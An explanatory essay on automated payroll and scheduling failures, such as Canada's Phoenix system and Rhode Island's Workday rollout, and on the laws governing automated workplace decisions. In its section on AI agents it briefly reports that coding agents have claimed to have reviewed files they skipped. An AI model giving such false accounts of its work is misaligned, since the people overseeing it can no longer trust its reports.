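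Canada's government is running a similar comparison as it replaces its payroll system, Phoenix, with Dayforce. According to the government's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), staff clean the data before moving them, then compare what the two systems would pay the same employees for the same periods. This is a good way to find unexpected differences, but Phoenix often pays people wrongly, so two matching results can both be wrong.

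Replacing a system can also cause new errors. In January 2026, moving Canadian pension accounts to a new computer system disrupted payments to about 85,000 pensioners, according to the Western Standard's *Ottawa spends $8 million on overtime as Old Age Security payments lag*. This was a benefits system rather than a workplace one, but an employer moving payroll records to a new system takes a similar risk.

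Finally, the chain has to tell the people affected. The manager can apologise in person, but head office should write to every affected worker, including those who have left, listing the dates, the amounts and someone to contact. If it just adds $16 to a cashier's pay, she can't tell whether the figure is right. If the letter lists three missed breaks and she remembers five, her reply may reveal a problem with the search.

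### Are biased algorithms easier to fix than biased people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the best-known argument that software is easier to repair in a 2019 New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He compared two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictional job applications with randomly assigned names. Applications with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

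In the other study, he, Ziad Obermeyer and their colleagues examined a program that selected patients for extra medical care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that to measure how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the program predicted, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

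There was no comparable way to change the thousands of people who read job applications. The experiment also couldn't show which of them had discriminated, because employers respond to individual applications for many reasons.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make a similar argument about proving discrimination in court. A recruiter may hide her reasons or not know them, but an investigator can examine an algorithm's training data and objective, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes. Their argument depends on rules that make companies keep this information and let investigators use it.

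The argument also applies to the break rule, as the three test shifts show. But the conditions for repairing the health program were unusually good, since the researchers had detailed data and a manufacturer willing to help. Without old versions of the break rule, the chain couldn't tell when the fault began. If the supplier controls the code, the chain may know what is wrong and still have to wait for the next update. And if payroll has already copied the wrong data, correcting the rota doesn't correct payroll, and the next transfer may copy the error back into the rota.

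Employers can also lose the people who know how to do the work by hand. This happened in Canada, where the software was only part of the problem.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016, Canada's government replaced a 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix. It also moved pay processing for 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that the government eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It replaced them with 550 positions at the centre, 460 of them for pay advisers. Immediately afterwards, people started being paid late, in the wrong amount or not at all.

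No single faulty rule caused the Phoenix failure. The government customised Phoenix to handle its many complicated pay rules, but staff still had to process some kinds of pay by hand. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing from Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the system, attributes the failure to underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and centralise the work at the same time. Early problems involved overtime, shift work, transfers between departments, and extra pay for temporarily doing a more senior job.

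The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union, puts more weight on the lost staff. In a statement for the system's tenth anniversary, PIPSC (2026) said the government had ignored documented risks and that the expertise needed to fix Phoenix was gone when the system began to fail. The union has an interest in protecting public-sector jobs, but later staffing supports its point. By March 2025, the pay centre had more than 1,800 compensation professionals, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. That is about 1.5 times the number of positions cut.

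The Auditor General's office reports that 29% of employees still had an error in their basic pay or their pay for temporary senior work in the 2024–25 financial year. About two-thirds of the errors it found came from incorrect data entry, and the rest from delays in processing changes. Rerunning the payroll can't repair these errors until someone finds and enters the right information.

Public Services and Procurement Canada says that pay accuracy averaged 98.4% at the end of 2025, which could be consistent with the earlier figure. If 98.4% of individual payments are correct, employees receive 26 payments a year and errors are independent, about 34% of employees will have at least one error during the year.

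### The backlog

The department's monthly figures show steady progress at the pay centre, which now serves 49 departments and agencies:

| Date | Pay transactions waiting | Waiting for over a year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 327,000 | 161,000 |
| September 2025 | 287,000 | 136,000 |
| March 2026 | 206,000 | 92,000 |

Of the 206,000 transactions in the middle column in March 2026, 74,000 were still within the time the department allows, so not everything in that column is late or an error. But the government had meant to clear all transactions at least a year old by that month, and at the average rate over the previous 11 months, that would take until about the middle of 2027.

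The Auditor General's office counted more than 233,000 late transactions at the end of September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. About 7% of these were more than six years old. The department's dashboard showed only 186,000 at about the same time, perhaps because it excludes transactions that aren't ready to process.

Over the 12 months in the department's figures, the pay centre processed about 1.49 million transactions and received 1.37 million new ones, so about 92% of its processing only kept pace with new arrivals. The number of new transactions may soon rise, because the government plans to cut about 40,000 jobs from the 2023–24 peak, and Phoenix has struggled to process departures and transfers.

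Official reports also understate how long people wait. The Auditor General's office found that the department didn't count the time it spent waiting for other departments to provide or correct documents, or the time spent verifying the work. If an adviser spends 10 days on a case and waits 60 days for a form, the department reports 10 days, but the employee has waited at least 70. The retail chain should measure from the missed break to the day the worker receives the money.

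### Overpayments, costs and a replacement

Some repairs take money from employees. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada, about 70% of overpayments happen because a change was entered or processed late. For example, if someone starts unpaid leave in March but nobody processes it until May, Phoenix may pay her for two months when she wasn't working. The department has increased its efforts to recover overpayments since October 2021.

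Recovering an overpayment can be difficult even when the debt is real. Karine Chawla, a federal employee who had taken unpaid leave to care for a critically ill relative, was told she owed $35,000 for overpayments dating back to 2017. According to Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*, she said the total included money she had already repaid and that most of the debt was older than the six-year limit for recovery. Without a reliable record of each payment and repayment, neither she nor her employer can easily check the total.

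The repairs have been expensive. A senior official put the cost to taxpayers at more than C$5 billion, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. That is roughly C$12,000 for each of the 430,000 current and former employees Phoenix paid in 2024–25. PIPSC says that IBM, which developed the system, has received more than C$650 million under a contract that began at C$5.7 million. Another union, PSAC, says in *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* that the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reports on Phoenix's costs, which would make it harder to judge whether the repairs are worth the money.

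The government is using more automation to clear the backlog. In an early test, 30 compensation advisers used an AI assistant to process over 4,300 backlog transactions in a few months, according to the news site iNFOnews. That is about 143 per adviser, while the pay centre processes about 50 a month by hand for each of its 1,800 compensation staff. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that the assistant made the advisers faster, although old cases may take longer than new ones.

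Glass (2025), in *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'*, reported that Ava would have to clear 160,000 cases in 15 months. After nine months, the government's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* listed the target as 9% complete. The strategy describes the target slightly differently, as building automation for 160,000 cases to reduce future manual work, so Ava may have helped with more cases than the 9% suggests. But the share of transactions processed automatically didn't rise over the year to March 2026, going from 28% in the first month to 24% in the last.

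According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction*, the assistant gives compensation staff advice and information to help them close cases, but doesn't decide cases alone. This seems sensible when the underlying data are often wrong, provided that staff have time to check the advice. If the assistant accepted a wrong leave date and closed the case itself, it would reduce the backlog without correcting the person's pay.

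As of late 2026, Phoenix is still in use. The government planned to start testing Dayforce across departments in the summer of 2026, switch the first three organisations in 2027–28, and move the rest by March 2031 instead of 2034, the original deadline. The shorter schedule reduces the time spent running two systems at once, but also the time available to clear the backlog. The Auditor General's office warns that unprocessed transactions could carry existing errors into Dayforce.

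Many of the complicated rules will also carry over to Dayforce. One of the main lessons from Phoenix was to simplify them before changing systems, but the government has made slow progress in negotiations with unions. By September 2025, it had asked for three custom additions to handle rules that might stay. The number is now nine, according to the department's May 2026 briefing, far fewer than the hundreds in Phoenix. The preliminary estimate for the whole replacement is C$4.2 billion, excluding the cost to departments of switching.

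Mullainathan's argument helps very little with a failure like this. A programmer can correct a faulty line of Phoenix's code, but most of the repair work is finding out when someone's leave began or what job she was doing in 2019.

### Rhode Island's new payroll software

Rhode Island's state government had a smaller failure after it replaced an old payroll system with one based on Workday. About a month later, three unions complained of missing wages, unpaid overtime and wrong deductions, and the correctional officers' union said the problems had lasted three consecutive pay periods. An official at the largest of the three said the state had resolved some complaints but more arrived every day, according to Providence Business News' *State employee unions demand accountability for paycheck errors amid new software rollout*.

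If many of these complaints had a common cause, answering them one at a time would repair the damage slowly. The state could search the payroll for other people with the same missing overtime, just as the chain could search for six-hour shifts. Otherwise, it would help only people who read their payslips carefully and complain.

The unions blamed Workday, but a separate company was responsible for configuring and supporting the state's version. A wrong overtime payment could therefore come from the software, the configuration or the data the state supplied. Each organisation can reasonably suspect the others, and the worker can't tell who needs to act. A contract should specify who has to investigate and how quickly, so that employees don't wait for their pay while the companies argue.

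### Rules, trained models and AI agents

Fixed rules are the easiest to repair because the same data and settings normally produce the same result, and a programmer can see what the rule does. But a system may contain hundreds of interacting rules, so a small correction can have unexpected effects.

A *trained model* has learned patterns from past examples, so there may be no single line of code to correct. Suppose the chain's forecasting model underestimates Easter sales, and the supplier retrains it with more Easter data. Its forecasts for ordinary weekends may change too. If the old model was badly wrong for 50 of 1,000 half-hour periods, the new version might fix 30 of these but get 15 others wrong that the old one got right. The total falls to 35, but some stores now have problems they didn't have before.

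Managers may make this worse if they keep correcting forecasts that the new model gets right, so the supplier should tell them what changed, not only that accuracy improved. The supplier could instead leave the model alone and add a fixed increase for Easter. That is easier to test, but dozens of such patches would be hard to maintain.

Data from a faulty period can also prolong an error. If a model is trained on staffing data from the six weeks when nobody got a break, it may predict that four cashiers can do the work of five. Correcting the break rule doesn't change that prediction. The supplier has to exclude or correct the data from those weeks and retrain the model.

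AI agents are harder to investigate because the same request may produce different actions. The language model may generate its words partly at random, its supplier may have updated it, or the messages and files it reads may have changed. If the store's agent misreads "I'm away until Friday" in one run out of ten, ten test runs have a 35% chance of all going well. If the error is still there, it takes 29 runs to have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

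Asking the agent why it made the mistake may not help, because it generates a new answer that may sound convincing without describing what happened. For example, coding agents have claimed to have reviewed files that they skipped. An investigator needs records from other systems, such as the messages sent from the company's account and the changes in the payroll database.

Only some of the agent's actions are easy to reverse. A payroll clerk can restore the missing day of holiday pay, but once the cashier has read a work message in Spain, nobody can reverse that. An agent that can change pay or contact staff should therefore make reversal possible, for instance by preparing changes as drafts and saving the previous value of every record.

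### What money can't put back

Fully repairing a pay error may cost more than the missing wages, even though pay is, in principle, among the easiest things to restore. *Some VA employees' overtime pay will be delayed by software problems* (Shane, 2025) reported that timecard software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs malfunctioned for nearly a week in March 2025, delaying some employees' overtime pay. The department could still pay the full amount later, but an employee who needed it for rent that week might have had to pay a late fee or borrow money.

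The chain can compensate a cashier for a missed break, a night of poor sleep or an evening away from a child, but it can't give them back. This is true whether the manager or the software made the mistake, but the software's mistake affects far more people before anyone notices, and each of them may have a different loss. A standard payment of $16 may be enough for someone who ate lunch an hour late but far too little for someone with diabetes who couldn't eat on time.

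The repair can also do harm. Chawla said that since receiving the letter about her overpayments, she had been awake at 3 a.m. most nights, worrying that more debts would follow. Cancelling the whole debt later would not undo that distress. An employer that has overpaid someone should check the amount and show its calculation before demanding the money, since a few more weeks of delay would do the employer little harm by comparison.

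Urgent cases also need a faster route than the normal queue. Canada introduced emergency salary advances, which let people pay their bills before anyone has worked out the exact error. In Rhode Island, one union said a member undergoing cancer treatment faced leave without pay because nobody had processed the required documents during the system change. A case like that should come before a wrong deduction of a few dollars, even if the deduction is older.

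Compensation for wider harm can take years to arrange. PIPSC is still asking the Canadian government for a new damages agreement for employees affected since 31 March 2020. The cost of returning lost pay is therefore a poor measure of the harm to workers when an employer is deciding whether to prevent errors or repair them later. If a change could leave someone without childcare the next day, it is worth having a person check it first, even if payroll could easily pay her afterwards.

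### Why trust may not return with the money

The people affected also have to decide whether to trust the corrected system. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on how people react to mistakes in government services. Participants learned about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to fail. They generalised the failure more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

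The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are. A cashier probably won't conclude from one manager's mistake about the break rule that every other manager will get it wrong too. But if the scheduling software makes the same mistake, she may start to distrust the payroll software, even if a different company made it. This distrust is broader than algorithm aversion towards the system that failed, because she may never have seen the payroll software make a mistake.

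Her suspicion may be justified if the two systems share data or a supplier, and the chain can't expect her to know whether they do. The chain could tell her which systems used the faulty rule, show that it has tested the others, and let her check her own hours and pay.

People may also be less angry at software than at a person. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm had no prejudiced motives. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. Employers therefore have a reason to blame "the system" when they apologise, even though people at the company chose the software and its settings.

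In these experiments, people mostly reacted to descriptions of failures. The experiments didn't follow employees whose pay had been wrong for years, and they don't show which kind of apology or correction restores trust. Someone who has had ten wrong payslips will probably want to see several correct ones before she believes the problem is over. She may reasonably keep checking after that, and an employer that wants to find its remaining errors should make checking easy.

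## What can workers do about a wrong automated decision?

The worker affected by a software mistake is often the first to notice it. If the rota gives a cashier a Tuesday evening shift, she knows at once that it clashes with her classes, while her manager may have approved it in seconds. But she may not know whether her manager or the software chose the shift, which record it came from, or whether her colleagues have the same problem. She can usually get one shift moved without knowing any of this, but she needs to know more to stop the same shift coming back next week or to challenge a warning for missing it.

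### Which errors do workers report?

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chain's software makes two kinds of mistake in one week. It schedules 100 shifts at times when people have said they can't work, and 200 six-hour shifts without the legal meal break. If 90% of people notice a clash with their own plans and half of those complain, managers hear about 45 clashes. If only 30% know the break rule well enough to notice a missing break, and a tenth of those complain, managers hear about 6. Managers who judge by complaints would think clashes were more than seven times as common as missing breaks, when they are actually half as common.

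Workers can't object to some errors because they have no way to notice them, such as when they are never offered a shift. One worker told Lynn and colleagues that he had applied for a shift in the software, then gone to his manager's office to ask for it. About 15 people had applied before him, but the manager gave him the shift because he was there and it began in two hours. The other applicants presumably saw only that they hadn't got the shift, and some may have blamed the software for a choice the manager made in person.

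People also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, at least until the employer asks for the money back. Some are afraid to complain. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. A cashier who thinks she gets good shifts because she is easy to schedule may keep quiet for a similar reason.

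### What pooling complaints adds

Six complaints a week across 40 stores is about one per store every seven weeks, so each manager can reasonably treat a complaint as a one-off and schedule a break for that worker. On a single list, six complaints in a week about shifts of exactly six hours look like a software fault. A union representative or head office could keep this list. It has to record the date, the shift and what was wrong, because six entries that say "bad rota" would reveal very little.

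A collective complaint led to one of the largest fines under European data protection law. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000.

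The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers can easily tell that their accounts are closed, but it is much harder for them to find out that nobody reviewed their case or anyone else's.

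Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*. The complaint doesn't show how many drivers wrongly lost their accounts, because those who joined it were not a random sample.

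Pooling was also slow. The fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't compensate the drivers. Formosa Deportiva reports that PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to get them compensation.

A 2020 case in Bologna is closer to the cashier's situation because it concerned access to shifts. Simet and Bacciarelli write that the food delivery company Deliveroo gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The court ruled this unlawful. A reviewer who compared each rider's score with their attendance record might have found every score correct, because the fault was in treating all absences alike. Trade unions brought the case under discrimination law, so they did not have to show that a particular score was wrong or that a person should have checked it.

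### What do the laws require, and when?

Suppose the chain also has stores in the Netherlands and California. Four recent or widely used laws on automated decisions could affect its staff, but they mostly cover dismissal, discipline and app-based work, with much less on ordinary rotas.

| Law | Does it cover an ordinary rota? | Duties before a decision takes effect | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
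| GDPR Article 22, in force since 2018 | Only if software decides alone and the effect on the worker is significant | Don't make the decision this way unless an exception applies | Under some exceptions, let the worker contest it and ask for a person to intervene |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Sometimes, depending on how the software allocates work | Appoint competent overseers and inform workers | Explain significant decisions on request |
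| Platform Work Directive, national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Only for platform work | Have a person decide on suspension or dismissal | Explain, review and correct |
| California's SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Not under its review duty, which covers discipline and dismissal | Have a person corroborate the software's output | Describe the worker's data on request |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer can still use such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the worker explicitly consents. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

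The autonomous version of the scheduling software decides alone, but cutting one shift by an hour probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though cutting the cashier's income by a fifth for several months might be. In the approval version, the manager formally makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 on that ground. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to software that recommends dismissals if managers almost always agree, although the case was about loans.

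### Real review or a rubber stamp?

Courts in Amsterdam have had to decide whether people at Uber really reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Uber had accused the drivers, who worked in the UK and Portugal, of fraud. The drivers argued that their dismissals were automated, while Uber said that specialist staff had investigated. In 2021, the district court accepted that the staff had been sufficiently involved, so Article 22 did not apply.

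The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. In related rulings, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about how their systems allocated work and set pay.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process, which shows how much the outcome depends on the evidence a company can produce. The employer needs to show what the reviewer looked at and what happened when the software was wrong. If reviewers or managers rarely override the software, that doesn't show that the review is fake or that they are missing errors.

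The Dutch regulator's case against Uber covers some of the same years but rests on a simpler finding. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), the regulator found no meaningful human involvement in the deactivations it examined.

### The AI Act and the ordinary rota

The EU's *AI Act* treats some workplace systems as high-risk, including those that make decisions affecting the terms of employment, evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that gives the best shifts to the fastest cashiers would probably count. Software that only matches workers' stated availability with predicted demand is a less clear case. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it may not cover a wrongly coded break rule.

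Under the EU AI Act, a worker who is significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. Employers that use these systems will have to tell workers and their representatives before introducing one, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers will have to design the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias.

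The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk workplace systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, the right to an explanation will help only workers who know or suspect that software was involved, and an employer who gives an explanation doesn't have to change the decision.

### Rules for platform work

The *Platform Work Directive* gives stronger rights, but to fewer workers. It applies to work that companies organise through apps or websites, such as delivery, ride-hailing, cleaning and translation. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains that the directive bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before substantially changing their automated systems.

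Platform workers can also ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent similar decisions. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to requiring the full repair of an error.

The cashier's job probably doesn't count as platform work, since the chain employs her directly to work in its own store. But according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), the directive can also apply to companies that don't think of themselves as part of the gig economy, if they provide services through an app and use automated systems to organise the work. The chain's home delivery service might therefore be covered.

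A directive generally gives workers rights against a private company only once their country has written it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done this with the directive by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

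Germany had not published a draft law to implement the EU Platform Work Directive by late November. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government does not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, so they would not help a German cashier even once in force. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, according to Human Rights Watch.

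### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bans employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision first. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

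A reviewer who uses only the software's own data may confirm its mistake. Suppose the store's AI agent misreads the cashier's "I'm away until Friday" and schedules her for Friday. She doesn't come in, and the attendance software recommends dismissing her. The reviewer sees her shift on the rota and no time clock entry, so the recommendation appears correct. Her original message would clear her, but the law does not clearly require the reviewer to look for it. An earlier version would have required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis.

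When the employer tells the cashier of the decision, it must also give her a notice saying that it primarily relied on software, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of that data, making a wrong entry easier to spot.

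Earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages, but the final law relies mainly on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors for enforcement. National Law Review (2026) notes that workers may be able to sue on the state's behalf for penalties, but can't use the law to recover lost wages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes two hours of a manager's time at $30 an hour, skipping it saves $60, so the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the employer has more than a 12% chance of having to pay. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping the check riskier.

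Under one provision, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system, so the worker doesn't have to find out what happened inside the company.

SB 947 does little about rotas. It bans using an automated system to break labour law, which could cover a rota with illegally short breaks, but that rota would already be illegal. The bill doesn't require anyone to corroborate a decision to cut the cashier's hours from 30 to 12 a week unless the cut is a form of discipline, even though losing most of her pay could hurt her more than a written warning.

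### Can a duty to review make things worse?

All four laws rely on people to check or correct automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking that these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can present the reviewer as a safeguard. If the system then harms someone, the reviewer may get the blame instead of the people who chose it.

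Whether he is right about a particular rule depends on what the employer would do without it. Suppose managers acting alone would wrongly dismiss 25 people a year, while software would wrongly dismiss 50, or 40 if a reviewer caught a fifth of its mistakes. If the employer would have used the software anyway, requiring review saves 10 jobs a year. If the employer adopts the software only because the review makes it look safe, 15 more people a year are wrongly dismissed than if managers had decided alone.

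Green suggests that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and submit that case to public review. His argument is about governments, which have to answer to voters. In a private company, workers' representatives could do part of this job if they could see the evidence and delay or block a system that fails.

Newer European laws, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, address some of his criticism by requiring reviewers to have competence, training and authority. European data protection regulators said in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The Amsterdam appeal shows that a court can reject an inadequate review.

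Review time is harder to regulate, and none of the four laws specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case. Someone with 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The laws also don't require employers to show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors. Much of Green's objection therefore still applies, because a qualified reviewer with full authority can miss most of the mistakes, as many participants in the laboratory experiments did.

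The case for reviewing decisions is stronger when workers dispute them. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that errors could be far more common among disputed deactivations than in a draft rota.

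That makes a reviewer's job much easier. Suppose 45% of disputed decisions are wrong, and the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. About 93% of the reversals are correct, compared with 14% of the flags from the equally accurate tool that checked draft rotas, where errors were rare. The worker can also supply evidence the software never had, such as her message about Friday. But the worker may already have lost pay or her job by the time of the review, so the most serious decisions also need a check before they take effect.

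### When the legal rule is part of the software

Employers can also build legal rules into the software to block illegal shifts before anyone has to complain. The interviews by Lynn and colleagues show why this is often less effective than it sounds.

One manager's software displayed a very small warning triangle when someone had less than eight hours between shifts. She still found it easy to create such shifts because the symbol was so small, and she wished the software would block them. Another manager had believed that his software automatically made schedules legal, but he had to use separate reports to find violations.

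If the software blocked illegal shifts, managers would not need to notice a warning triangle, but a wrongly coded rule would also block legal shifts. A store might then be unable to cover a Saturday, and the manager would have a strong reason to arrange the shift outside the software, where nobody could check it.

A screen's design can also lead workers to give up a right by accident. One regulator described Fair Workweek rules that entitle workers to extra pay when they stay more than 15 minutes late. In one product he reviewed, workers saw the option to accept this pay only if they first declined to waive it. He told the developers that this was cheating. He also noticed that consent screens often used dense legal language, so people who struggled with it might have to ask their manager which button to press.

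Managers can also get around the rules. Some systems let them select the reason for a late schedule change, and one regulator had seen managers choose the reason that avoided extra pay. In each case, the software records that the worker agreed or that the employer owed nothing. An auditor who checks only this record will find no violation, even if workers could report one.

Regulators have sometimes discovered such gaps by talking to workers. In Seattle, for example, an employer who wants to avoid the extra pay must get the worker's consent and have a one-on-one conversation with her. One regulator said workers never reported having had this conversation, even though the box on the form had a signature next to it. Other regulators found that schedules didn't match timesheets, or that payroll records contradicted the exemptions employers claimed.

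Employers can be misled as well. A family-owned franchise asked its corporate office to recommend compliance software, and the city then found more violations than the business had ever had. A defence lawyer said he had persuaded a city to reduce its demands by showing that his clients had used such software to try to comply. If regulators give employers much credit for using the software, employers have less reason to test whether it works.

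The interviews can't show how common these problems are, and Lynn and colleagues did not speak to the developers. Some participants also saw benefits. Software can reveal that a manager has edited someone's hours, and a working product makes it harder for companies to claim that compliance is impossible.

Lynn and colleagues suggest that regulators examine the screens as well as the data, and that workers have an anonymous way to report wrong records to regulators. Until they have one, the cashier's best protection may be her own records. Regulators already use text messages and workers' testimony to check employers' claims. A reviewer could compare the software's record with a photo of the rota taken the day it came out, a note of the hours she worked and a copy of her message about Friday.
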